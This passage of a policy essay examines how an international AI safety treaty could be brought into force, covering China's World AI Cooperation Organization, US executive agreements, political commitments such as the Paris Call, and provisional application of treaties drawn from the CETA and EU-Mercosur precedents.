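More countries joined within weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

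Ratification has been quick so far. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November, in a decision reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that China was "taking the lead to ratify", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reports that on 18 November Russia published a government order that accepted the agreement and required its foreign ministry to notify China.

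The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications under Article 15, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Once China and Russia have formally completed theirs, one more country will be enough.

A threshold of three ratifications lets an organisation start quickly, but Magliveras points out a risk. WAICO's Council decides by consensus where possible, and otherwise by two thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of all members. If only three states had ratified, two would make a quorum, and Magliveras concludes that one vote in favour could then carry a decision. That is true only if the other state abstains, since one vote out of two falls short of two thirds. Even so, two governments could adopt the financial rules and set the contributions for an organisation that 38 had signed up to. A preparatory commission of all the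 signatories would have avoided this by letting every founding member help draft those rules before the first three took control.

WAICO does not appear to have such a commission. The agreement provides for a Council and a Secretariat, but both belong to the organisation once it exists. The day after the signing, China promised to work with the founding members for WAICO's "early operation", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). In November the ministry was still speaking of efforts to get it "up and running". Neither statement mentions an interim head, interim staff or a budget.

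The work announced so far is China's own. In the July statement, the Chinese Foreign Ministry lists 5,000 places on AI training programmes for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, writes in the institute's August collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), that WAICO mostly looks like a way to group activities that China already runs with individual countries. China's ratification since then makes the organisation more likely to exist, but does not change what it would do.

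The organisation has a safety purpose but apparently imposes no safety duties on its members. Its aims under Article 2 include addressing AI risks collectively and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Article 3 limits its functions to civilian AI. They include matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning governance rules and technical standards, supporting open-source development and cooperating with other organisations. None of the functions that Magliveras describes would require a member to test a model, report an incident or limit a training run.

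WAICO could take on more later. Magliveras suggests that it might produce legally binding principles without a further treaty, and notes that its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could in theory set up a technical committee on safety testing. Membership is open to every state. Blablová, in the CEIAS collection, adds that the organisation could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models, which are spreading quickly through its member countries.

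However, WAICO has serious drawbacks as the home of a treaty on catastrophic risk. The United States and the European Union are not members, and Magliveras expects the EU never to join. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) cites analysts who see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. Its funding rules are also a poor fit for an inspectorate. Members will pay contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, but WAICO may also accept money from corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organization's purposes. If an agency that inspected AI companies took their money, that would cast doubt on its findings.

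### Whether existing AI bodies could fill in

States negotiating an AI treaty might prefer to borrow staff who already know the subject. The most obvious source is the national AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. Their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten initial members, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

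These institutes have staff whose job is to test frontier models, which a new commission would lack. By the time of that first meeting, American, British and Singaporean staff had tested the same Meta model to compare their methods. A technical working group would do similar work, and the WHO's Interim Commission is a precedent for taking over work already under way.

The network would be poorly suited to serve as a secretariat, though, because each institute belongs to a national government and follows that government's priorities. The network is also a forum for cooperation, without the legal personality to employ staff or sign an agreement with a host country. A Chinese developer would have little reason to trust an American or British agency with its records, and American developers would have little reason to trust a Chinese one.

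China was not among the network's initial members. In February 2025, it launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A preparatory commission could involve China by inviting the association and the network's institutes to second experts to the same working group, without asking China to join a network that others had founded.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has wider political reach but is less suited to the job. The General Assembly set out its terms of reference in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence. They are not administrators, and their reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. If the panel had to run a treaty's budget or rule on a state's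 declarations, it would lose some of the independence that makes its reports useful. Magliveras argues that none of the UN's work on AI can lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

The panel's history also suggests that new institutions may meet resistance. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against, even though the panel has no power over any company.

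The UN Secretariat would be a more workable choice, since it already supports the panel and served the High Seas commission. Its staff could register signatories, arrange meetings and circulate drafts from the first day, while the safety institutes supplied technical experts and the panel supplied evidence. This would still depend on American consent, because several of the leading developers are based in the United States. If the United States refused to work through the UN, the signatories would have to give the commission its own legal personality and staff, as states did for the chemical weapons commission.

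### Institutions without obligations

Critics can argue that a commission without obligations lets ministers appear to make progress while developers train whatever they like. The chemical weapons commission worked for more than four years before the convention obliged any state to declare or destroy a weapon.

This objection is right that a commission does nothing to stop a dangerous system from appearing before the treaty is in force, and nobody should present it as a substitute for a limit. Advocates of building the institutions first would have to reply that a limit nobody can check would do little more. That reply is fairly persuasive for a compute threshold, but much less so for a duty to report incidents, because states could start reporting without an inspectorate.

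The objection is stronger against some institutions than others. The chemical weapons commission worked from a finished treaty that specified what states had to declare and what inspectors could visit, and its members could see whether the manuals and inspectors were ready. WAICO's founding agreement has no comparable list of duties, so WAICO could be fully staffed and busy for years without bringing any limit on AI closer. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions also matter because they bring governments together, train officials and set standards, which gradually shapes what counts as good practice. This is probably true, but the practices they spread may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

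Building the institutions first is therefore a weaker idea if states found the commission before agreeing on the obligations. States that agreed on the obligations first could write dated tasks into the founding resolution, such as developing a method for counting training compute within a year and holding trial inspections at volunteer data centres within two. Missed deadlines would at least be visible, and the trials would show governments whether inspectors could check the limit they had signed.

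Early preparation can also go out of date. A testing standard written in 2027 may be of little use by 2031, whereas the rules for inspecting a chemical plant changed slowly. This is a reason to spend more of the early money on staff who can keep revising the methods, and less on detailed manuals. Keeping that staff would make a long wait more expensive, since the signatories would have to pay them until the treaty was ratified, and the test ban's preparatory commission has been waiting since 1996.

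## The case for agreements that need no ratification

States could avoid a long delay like the test ban treaty's by putting their AI commitments in an agreement that needs no ratification. On this view, provisional application solves a problem that drafters create by writing a treaty that needs many ratifications.

They have five main alternatives.

| Instrument | Legal force | Earliest start | Main weakness |
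|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement binding on signature | Binding | The day ministers sign | Many constitutions still require a parliamentary vote first |
| US executive agreement | Binding | The day of signature, or after a vote in Congress | A later president can usually end it |
| Political commitment | None | The day leaders announce it | Other states have no legal claim if a government breaks it |
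| Treaty with a threshold of two or three ratifications | Binding on states that ratify | Weeks or months | The states that matter most may stay out |
| UN Security Council resolution | Binding on all UN members, if the Council so decides | The day of the vote | Any of five states can veto it |

US executive agreements overlap with treaties that bind on signature, because an executive agreement is a treaty in international law and often binds both sides when they sign it. The term "executive agreement" describes only how the United States gives its consent.

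### Binding agreements that start quickly

The Vienna Convention lets governments skip ratification by using a definitive signature or, under Article 13, by exchanging letters.

The best precedent for AI is probably the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum to set it up. The memorandum took effect that day, and the line was working by the end of August. Two later agreements also took effect when they were signed. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1988 they promised at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

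All three agreements oblige governments to communicate, but none limits what they may build. When the same two governments capped their missiles in 1972, President Nixon sought Congress's approval. The precedents therefore support a binding duty to report AI incidents more than a training compute threshold.

A treaty that needs only a few states' consent to enter into force can be nearly as quick. The nuclear accident notification convention negotiated after Chernobyl needed the consent of only three states, which they could give just by signing. It opened for signature on 26 September 1986 and entered into force a month later, so it hardly needed its clause on provisional application.

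However, a low threshold does not make the remaining states ratify any sooner. The Soviet Union, where the accident had happened, ratified that December, and the United States took until September 1988. An AI treaty between three countries with no large developers could be in force within weeks and change nothing. Drafters could instead require ratification by only the United States and China, so that the treaty would take effect as soon as both had ratified. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement in less than four months, so the US Senate would probably be the slower of the two.

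The UN Security Council can impose legal duties on states without their signing a new treaty. In April 2004, after investigators uncovered the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's secret trade in nuclear technology, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member. The resolution requires all states to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. It also asked governments to report on their progress within six months.

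A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license large training runs. This would suit AI in one respect, because Resolution 1540 requires governments to control private actors, and private companies do most AI work. Developers also could not avoid the licensing requirement by moving to a country that had refused to sign a treaty.

But Resolution 1540 placed very little burden on the Council's five permanent members, since they already had the laws it required and none wanted terrorists to obtain their weapons. A limit on AI training would restrain leading companies in the United States and China, and either government could veto it. Some countries also objected in 2004 that the Council was legislating for states that had no vote. The resolution created a committee to review national reports but no inspectorate, and many governments were slow to pass the required laws.

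### How the United States can bind itself

US presidents rarely seek the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. The Congressional Research Service counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, so fewer than 6% of the country's binding agreements went through the Senate as treaties. Many of the executive agreements dealt with routine matters such as aid and military logistics, so the count is little evidence of which route a president would choose for a major security agreement.

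There are several kinds of executive agreement, and they differ in how much Congress takes part.

Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in each house. The main example in arms control is the interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. Nixon signed it in May 1972, both houses approved it by large majorities, and it entered into force on 3 October. That took a little over four months, less time than the Paris Agreement took. Because the interim agreement set a numerical limit between two nuclear rivals, it is the strongest evidence that the United States could accept a compute threshold quickly without a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

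The president can also rely on laws that Congress has already passed. In 2013 the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without a new vote, because the Obama administration concluded that existing environmental laws were enough to carry it out. This would be harder to do for AI, since Congress has not passed a general limit on training. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. A future president might be able to promise another government that American companies would report such runs, but a promise to stop them would probably need new legislation.

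Finally, the president can make an agreement alone, using constitutional powers over diplomacy and the armed forces. This kind of agreement is the fastest to make and the most limited. The Supreme Court upheld part of one in 1981, when it allowed President Carter's settlement with Iran to end claims in American courts, but it relied heavily on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements. Presidents have no comparable history of restricting AI companies by agreement with a foreign government. Whether a president may apply a treaty provisionally without Congress is a separate dispute.

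The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 could prevent the president from agreeing alone to limits on military AI systems. It requires either a treaty or further legislation before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". This requirement probably would not apply to a cap on commercial training runs, but it might apply to one that covered the Pentagon's own models. There is no ruling on how the law applies to AI.

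### Political commitments before AI

A political commitment avoids these questions because it creates no legal obligation. Governments usually signal this by writing "will" or "intend to" instead of the "shall" used in treaties, or by stating that the text is not a treaty.

Such promises have sometimes changed what governments do with their most dangerous weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later. The United States completed its withdrawal by July 1992, when a treaty would hardly have been ready to sign. But the pledges included no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had fully kept its side.

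A political commitment can also include inspections, even though it has no legal force. In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, 35 states from both Cold War blocs and neutral Europe promised to announce large military exercises in advance and to accept inspections on their territory. The document was not a treaty and did not need ratification. It took effect in January 1987, and American officers inspected a Soviet exercise that August. However, watching troops in the field revealed much less than access to a data centre might.

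### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Official talks between the US and Chinese governments on AI safety had been suspended for two years when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argued before the summit against attempting a package deal. In Thorbecke's view, each side needed only to see enough of what the other feared, and what it was doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

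The summit's results were modest. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council confirmed both points in nearly identical words. The main difference was that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

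*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the leaders had agreed only to discuss an incident mechanism, and quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The matching official statements are better evidence than this report, and they indicate that the governments did agree on the channel. But the sentence announcing it does not define an incident, give an opening date or oblige either side to report anything.

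The direct line for serious incidents was also slow to appear. Nearly seven weeks after the summit, it was still to be created in the next round of talks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The 1963 hotline was in operation ten weeks after signature, even though its engineers had to lay out a telegraph route across Europe.

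Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also about as informal as an agreement between governments can be. Bessent did not say what counts as a major action or how either country would know whether the other was complying.

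The same meeting showed the limits of what the US government would accept. Trump rejected global regulation of AI that day while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A faster instrument does not help if one government objects to the obligation itself.

### The Paris Call

The widest political commitment of the autumn came from France, where President Macron's office, the Élysée, published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft,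 Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

In the text's firmest commitment, developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down the models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

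Other passages give signatories much more discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practice. The declaration calls incident reporting urgent, but the signatories merely recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines or compute threshold and creates no body to check compliance. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

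The Paris Call sets no deadline, so nobody will be able to say that a signatory is late in carrying it out. A deadline would have made some difference even without legal force. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the date, and outsiders could name the companies that did.

One advantage of the declaration over a treaty is that companies could sign it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made promises about their own training runs even though the US government had not joined. A treaty would have applied to them only after the United States had joined it and passed any necessary laws.

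### What is lost without legal force

Suppose two governments promise to keep training runs below a threshold and one of them lets a company exceed it. If the promise was binding, the other government can demand that the breach stop, claim reparation and take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a duty it owes in return). If the promise was political, the other government can protest, break off talks or restrict exports, as far as its other obligations allow.

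This loss is real but smaller than it sounds. Governments rarely obtain reparation for a broken arms agreement, and no court could force a company to unlearn what it had gained from a training run. When the United States concluded that Russia had violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, its main remedy was to withdraw, which it could have done just as easily from a political commitment.

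*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that the technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. The importance of legal force depends partly on why governments would comply. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) contends that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If Martin and Kelly are right, each government would have a reason to keep even an informal promise as long as the other did.

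Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That condition is difficult to meet, and legal force adds little confidence if nobody can inspect a rival's data centres. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on frontier development. If so, a political commitment with inspections, like the Stockholm Document, might restrain developers better than a binding treaty without them. Neither the September summit nor the Paris Call provides for inspections.

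Whether an agreement is legally binding still matters inside a government. A minister who has signed a binding agreement can tell parliament that the country must pass a law to honour it. A political commitment gives officials a weaker argument against a ministry or company that wants an exception.

### Agreements that depend on one president

An executive agreement has legal force, but it can be short-lived. Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, Trump took the United States out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Biden's reporting rule for large training runs ended even sooner, because Trump revoked the order behind it on his first day back in office. A country that had accepted limits in exchange for those reports would have received them for little more than a year.

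Senate approval does not always keep the United States in a treaty. Presidents withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the 1987 missile treaty and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights without asking the Senate again, although it had consented to all three. Still, going through the Senate probably helps agreements last somewhat longer. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012 and found that those made as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Part of the reason may be that presidents send the Senate the agreements they most expect to last.

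Congress could make an executive agreement harder to leave. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids the president from withdrawing from NATO without the Senate's consent or a new act of Congress, and it could attach a similar condition to a law approving an AI agreement. The courts have not decided whether such a condition is constitutional. The law would also need a vote in Congress, which makes this route slower than an agreement the president signs alone.

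For now, an agreement that rests on presidential authority can go only as far as Trump wants. He has rejected global regulation but accepted an incident channel. He and Xi could make that channel legally binding with a short memorandum like the 1963 one, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

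## The case for waiting until parliaments consent

Opponents of provisional application argue that an AI treaty's obligations should wait until parliaments have approved them. If the treaty applied provisionally from signature, a minister could restrict domestic companies by signing it, and parliament would vote on the restriction months or years later. By then the companies would have changed their plans and other governments would have begun to comply. Voting against ratification would mean ending an arrangement already in operation, which is harder than declining to start one.

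The objection has more force for AI than for most arms control. A treaty on tanks or missiles mainly restrains a government's own armed forces. A training compute threshold would restrain private companies, and other obligations might stop a university from running an experiment or a programmer from publishing a model's files. In most democracies, a government can impose such restrictions only under a law passed by the legislature. Restrictions on publishing may also raise free speech issues. In 2000 an American appeals court held, in a dispute over encryption software, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether it also protects the numerical weights of a trained model is unsettled.

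This argument comes from constitutional law and disputes over trade agreements. Writers on AI governance have hardly discussed whether early application would be democratic.

### Consent, debate and reversal

Critics tend to run three complaints together, although each needs a different remedy.

The complaint about consent is that the executive binds people whose representatives have not agreed to the treaty. The complaint would apply even if the treaty were popular, well drafted and easy to leave, and only a parliamentary vote can resolve it.

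A lack of public debate is a separate problem from a lack of parliamentary consent, since either can occur without the other. Diplomats usually negotiate in private, so the months before ratification may be the first chance for companies, researchers and campaigners to study the final text and find its mistakes. For instance, a careless definition of a training run might cover scientific work unrelated to dangerous systems. In Britain, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but this rule does not prevent it from applying the treaty provisionally sooner.

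Early obligations are legally easy to undo, despite the complaint that they become hard to reverse. Under Article 25(2) of the Vienna Convention, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission decided against adding a general notice period, though a treaty can set its own. Under the Commission's Guideline 9, rights and obligations that arose during the provisional period normally survive its end.

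The practical obstacles are larger. Governments that have complied will feel cheated if a partner leaves, and officials get used to an arrangement that works. The United States and Cuba signed a maritime boundary treaty in December 1977 that the Senate has never approved. The two governments began applying it provisionally in January 1978 and then kept extending that arrangement two years at a time. This has done no great harm because the boundary suits both sides, but it shows how little pressure a government may feel to obtain a vote once it has what it wanted.

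A parliament that rejected the treaty could not reverse some effects of an AI obligation that had already been in force. Foreign inspectors would still know what they had learned about a company's methods, even after inspections ended. A company that had obeyed a compute limit for a year would still have lost that time, even if parliament lifted the limit the day after the vote.

### What national constitutions allow

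Countries disagree widely about how much a government may do before parliament votes. The United Nations has collected statements that dozens of governments made on this between 2012 and 2022. The table lists some of their rules, along with Switzerland's.

| State | When the government may apply a treaty early | Likely consequence for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Never, since Congress must approve first | No early obligations |
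| Australia | Rarely, for example in air services agreements | A non-binding promise instead |
| Finland | After parliament has approved any provisions that need its approval | An early start only if parliament votes early |
| Germany | Once national law already conforms to the treaty | Only duties that existing law covers |
| Estonia | If this does not restrict fundamental rights and freedoms | Perhaps incident reporting, but hardly a ban on publishing models |
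| Colombia | For economic or trade treaties agreed within an international organisation | Probably no early obligations |
| Switzerland | In cases of special urgency, to protect important interests | Six months to send the treaty to parliament |
| Belarus | For any kind of treaty | Any obligation the president or ministers accept |

In November 2012, Australia told the UN that provisional application "does not sit comfortably" with its parliament's review of treaties, because a treaty would bind Australia before the review had finished. The Australian government first obtains the executive's approval to sign a treaty, then submits the text to parliament before ratifying. Where an early start is important, Australia may instead exchange a political commitment with its treaty partner to apply the terms in the meantime.

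Brazil's position is firmer. It ratified the Vienna Convention with a reservation excluding Article 25, after its Congress objected to that article. Brazil does not mind if other countries apply a treaty provisionally towards it, but it will not do so itself. India said in 2016 that provisional application would go against dualism, the principle that a treaty has no effect in domestic law until the country's own institutions adopt it. By 2021 it had moved closer to the German view that a government may agree to apply a treaty provisionally if national law already conforms.

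Colombia entered a similar reservation under its old constitution, then partly relaxed its ban on early application in 1991. The president may now apply some economic treaties early but must send them to Congress immediately, and must stop applying them if Congress refuses approval. An AI safety treaty probably would not qualify, since the Colombian government says the exception should be read as narrowly as possible.

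Swiss law allows the government to apply a treaty provisionally but puts pressure on it to involve parliament. The government must submit the treaty to parliament within six months of starting provisional application, or the application lapses. It must also give up the plan if the responsible committees of both chambers oppose it. The six-month deadline doesn't cover parliament's vote, however, so provisional application can last much longer.

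These differences would make an automatic clause, which binds every signatory at once, a poor choice for a treaty meant to attract many countries. Brazil could not sign it without an exemption, and Finland would have to hold its vote before signing. An opt-in clause would let each government start when its own constitution allowed. But the states with the weakest parliamentary controls could then start soonest, an uncomfortable result for a treaty about consequential technology.

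### The United States and China

The US Constitution does not mention provisional application. The American government told the UN in 2013 that before agreeing to apply a provision early, it examines whether it can do so under domestic law. American lawyers generally treat a commitment to apply a treaty early as a temporary executive agreement, so its validity depends on the powers the president already has. The dispute is about whether a president may use those powers to begin applying a treaty that the Senate is still considering.

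The deep-sea mining agreement of 1994 is the main modern precedent. The Clinton administration applied it provisionally from that November, and the United States joined the new seabed authority as a provisional member. The agreement required provisional application to end by November 1998. The Senate had not voted by then, so the United States lost its membership. A defender of the Senate could say that the president had bypassed it for four years, or that the expiry date had worked as it should. The case is of little use as a guide to AI, because the president did not need to order any company to stop mining.

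*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is more relevant. President George W. Bush had ordered state courts to comply with an international judgment about Mexican prisoners, and the Supreme Court held that a president could not, acting alone, turn an international obligation of that kind into domestic law. By the same reasoning, a president might promise China an early compute threshold but be unable to enforce it against an American company without an act of Congress. The United States could then be in breach as soon as a company began a training run above the threshold. Waiting for Congress is therefore close to a practical necessity for a limit on companies, whatever one thinks of the democratic argument.

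China's constitutional position is less clear. The UN's collection has no entry for China. Under a 1990 law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese legislation. But China does not object to all provisional application, since it applied the deep-sea mining agreement provisionally before ratifying it in 1996.

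The Communist Party controls the Standing Committee, which is therefore very unlikely to overturn what the leadership has agreed. Early application would take a real decision away from Congress but very little away from its Chinese counterpart, an imbalance that American senators would surely notice. The Chinese government may also have reason to want the vote first, since it could reasonably doubt a promise that Congress might later refuse to ratify.

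### When national law is no excuse

A government that takes on an early obligation it cannot fulfil at home has little defence under international law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, and the International Law Commission's Guideline 10 extends this rule to provisional application. If a government has agreed to prevent training runs above a threshold and its parliament then refuses to pass the necessary law, the state is still responsible for the breach.

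Belgium told the UN that provisional application can bind it internationally, but that a treaty has no effect in Belgian law without parliamentary assent. If a Belgian government applied a treaty provisionally without that assent, it could have a duty to other states to limit its companies while its own courts ignored the limit.

Article 46 contains a narrow exception, which Guideline 11 repeats for provisional application. A state may argue that its consent was invalid because the official who gave it had no authority under national law, but the violation must be "manifest" and concern a rule of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any other state acting in good faith and following normal practice. The exception covers only rules about who may agree to a treaty, so it does not help a government that had authority to sign but lacked a law to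 make companies comply.

Nigeria invoked Article 46 at the International Court of Justice against a 1975 declaration on its maritime boundary with Cameroon. Nigeria's head of state had signed the declaration with Cameroon's president, but Nigeria argued that its Supreme Military Council had never approved it. In 2002 the court accepted that rules on who may sign treaties are fundamentally important. But it held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that countries have no general duty to keep track of their neighbours' constitutions.

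After that ruling, Brazil would have a fairly good argument if one of its ministers agreed to apply an AI treaty early, because its reservation to Article 25 is public. Australia's argument would be weaker because it describes its reluctance as a general practice with exceptions.

The rule protects states that relied in good faith on another government's signature, and treaties would be worth little without it. It also strengthens the democratic objection, because citizens could win a case in their own constitutional court and their country might still be in breach of its international obligations.

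Drafters can reduce this risk with a limitation clause, which confines provisional application to what a state's own constitution and laws allow. Guideline 12 confirms that states may agree to one. Russia relied on the limitation clause in the Energy Charter Treaty, and on its own constitution, in the litigation over the oil company Yukos.

### The EU-Canada agreement

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) removes most tariffs between Canada and the European Union. The parties signed it in October 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since 21 September 2017. It cannot fully enter into force until every EU member state has ratified it, because some provisions fall under national powers.

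The European Parliament consented in February 2017, before the treaty provisionally took effect. Canada had also passed an implementing law and changed the necessary regulations by then, which its government told the United Nations was its usual practice. Most national parliaments in Europe had not yet voted.

Opponents in Germany had already asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop their government from agreeing to CETA's provisional application. On 13 October 2016 the court refused, but it set three conditions. Provisional application could cover only matters that undoubtedly fell within the EU's powers. Decisions by the joint committee, which manages the agreement for both sides, needed sufficient democratic backing until the court gave its final ruling. Germany also had to be able to end provisional application on its own. The EU therefore left out several areas, including the new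 court for disputes between investors and governments. The Constitutional Court dismissed the main complaints in 2022, and the German parliament approved CETA that December.

The condition about the committee matters most for AI. An AI treaty would probably let a technical committee revise definitions and thresholds as the technology changed. If the committee could lower a compute threshold during the provisional period, companies would have to comply with a threshold that no parliament had seen even in draft. Drafters could prevent this by freezing the thresholds until the treaty enters into force, although frozen thresholds may soon be out of date. They could also let national parliaments veto each change.

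The right to end provisional application has proved weaker than it looked. When the EU's governments authorised the signing of CETA, they declared that provisional application would end if ratification failed permanently and the government concerned formally notified the others. Cyprus's parliament voted against CETA in the summer of 2020, and the French Senate in March 2024. Neither government sent a notification, so CETA continued to apply, including in Cyprus and France. About ten member states had still not ratified it at the end of 2025.

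Part of this has an innocent explanation, since the Cypriot vote was largely about legal protection for halloumi cheese and the government hoped to bring the agreement back to parliament. But the critics are right that a parliament's refusal had no effect, because ending provisional application depended on the same executive that had agreed to it. A rule like Colombia's, which ends provisional application when the legislature refuses approval, would fix that.

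### The EU-Mercosur agreement

The European Parliament at least voted on CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, before it applied, but it did not get to vote on the EU's agreement with the South American trade bloc Mercosur before that agreement applied.

After about 25 years of negotiation, the European Commission presented the agreement in September 2025 as two texts. One is a broad partnership agreement that all 27 member states must ratify. The other is an interim trade agreement, which needs approval only from EU institutions and will end when the partnership agreement enters into force. The Council, where national governments vote, authorised signature and provisional application on 9 January 2026.

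The parties signed the EU-Mercosur agreement on 17 January. Four days later, members of the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was lawful, according to the European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026). In their resolution, *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026), they objected that splitting the agreement "circumvents national parliaments' right to ratify" the trade part.

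The request for the court's opinion did not stop the agreement, and it delayed the Parliament's vote. The legal scholar Gesa Kübek explains in Verfassungsblog's *Has the European Parliament Shot Itself in the Foot?* (2026) that under EU law the Council alone can decide on provisional application. The Parliament cannot vote on concluding the agreement while the court's opinion is pending.

Argentina and Uruguay ratified the EU-Mercosur agreement on 26 February. The next day, Commission President von der Leyen announced that the Commission would go ahead with provisional application. "'Provisional application' is, by its nature – provisional," she said in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the EU-Mercosur agreement*, adding that the EU could fully conclude the agreement only with the Parliament's consent. More than 170 civil society groups had urged the EU to wait for the Parliament's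 vote, according to Friends of the Earth Europe. Benoît Cassart, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, called the matter "a question of democratic respect", The Brussels Times reported in *Belgian francophone MEPs accuse Commission of 'forcing through' Mercosur deal*.

Their complaint was partly about custom. Since 2009 the EU had normally waited for the Parliament's consent before applying a trade agreement, as Julian Schramm notes in Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026). The exception was the post-Brexit agreement with Britain. A custom that depends on the executive's restraint is easiest to abandon when the executive thinks a matter is urgent, and governments would surely say AI is urgent.

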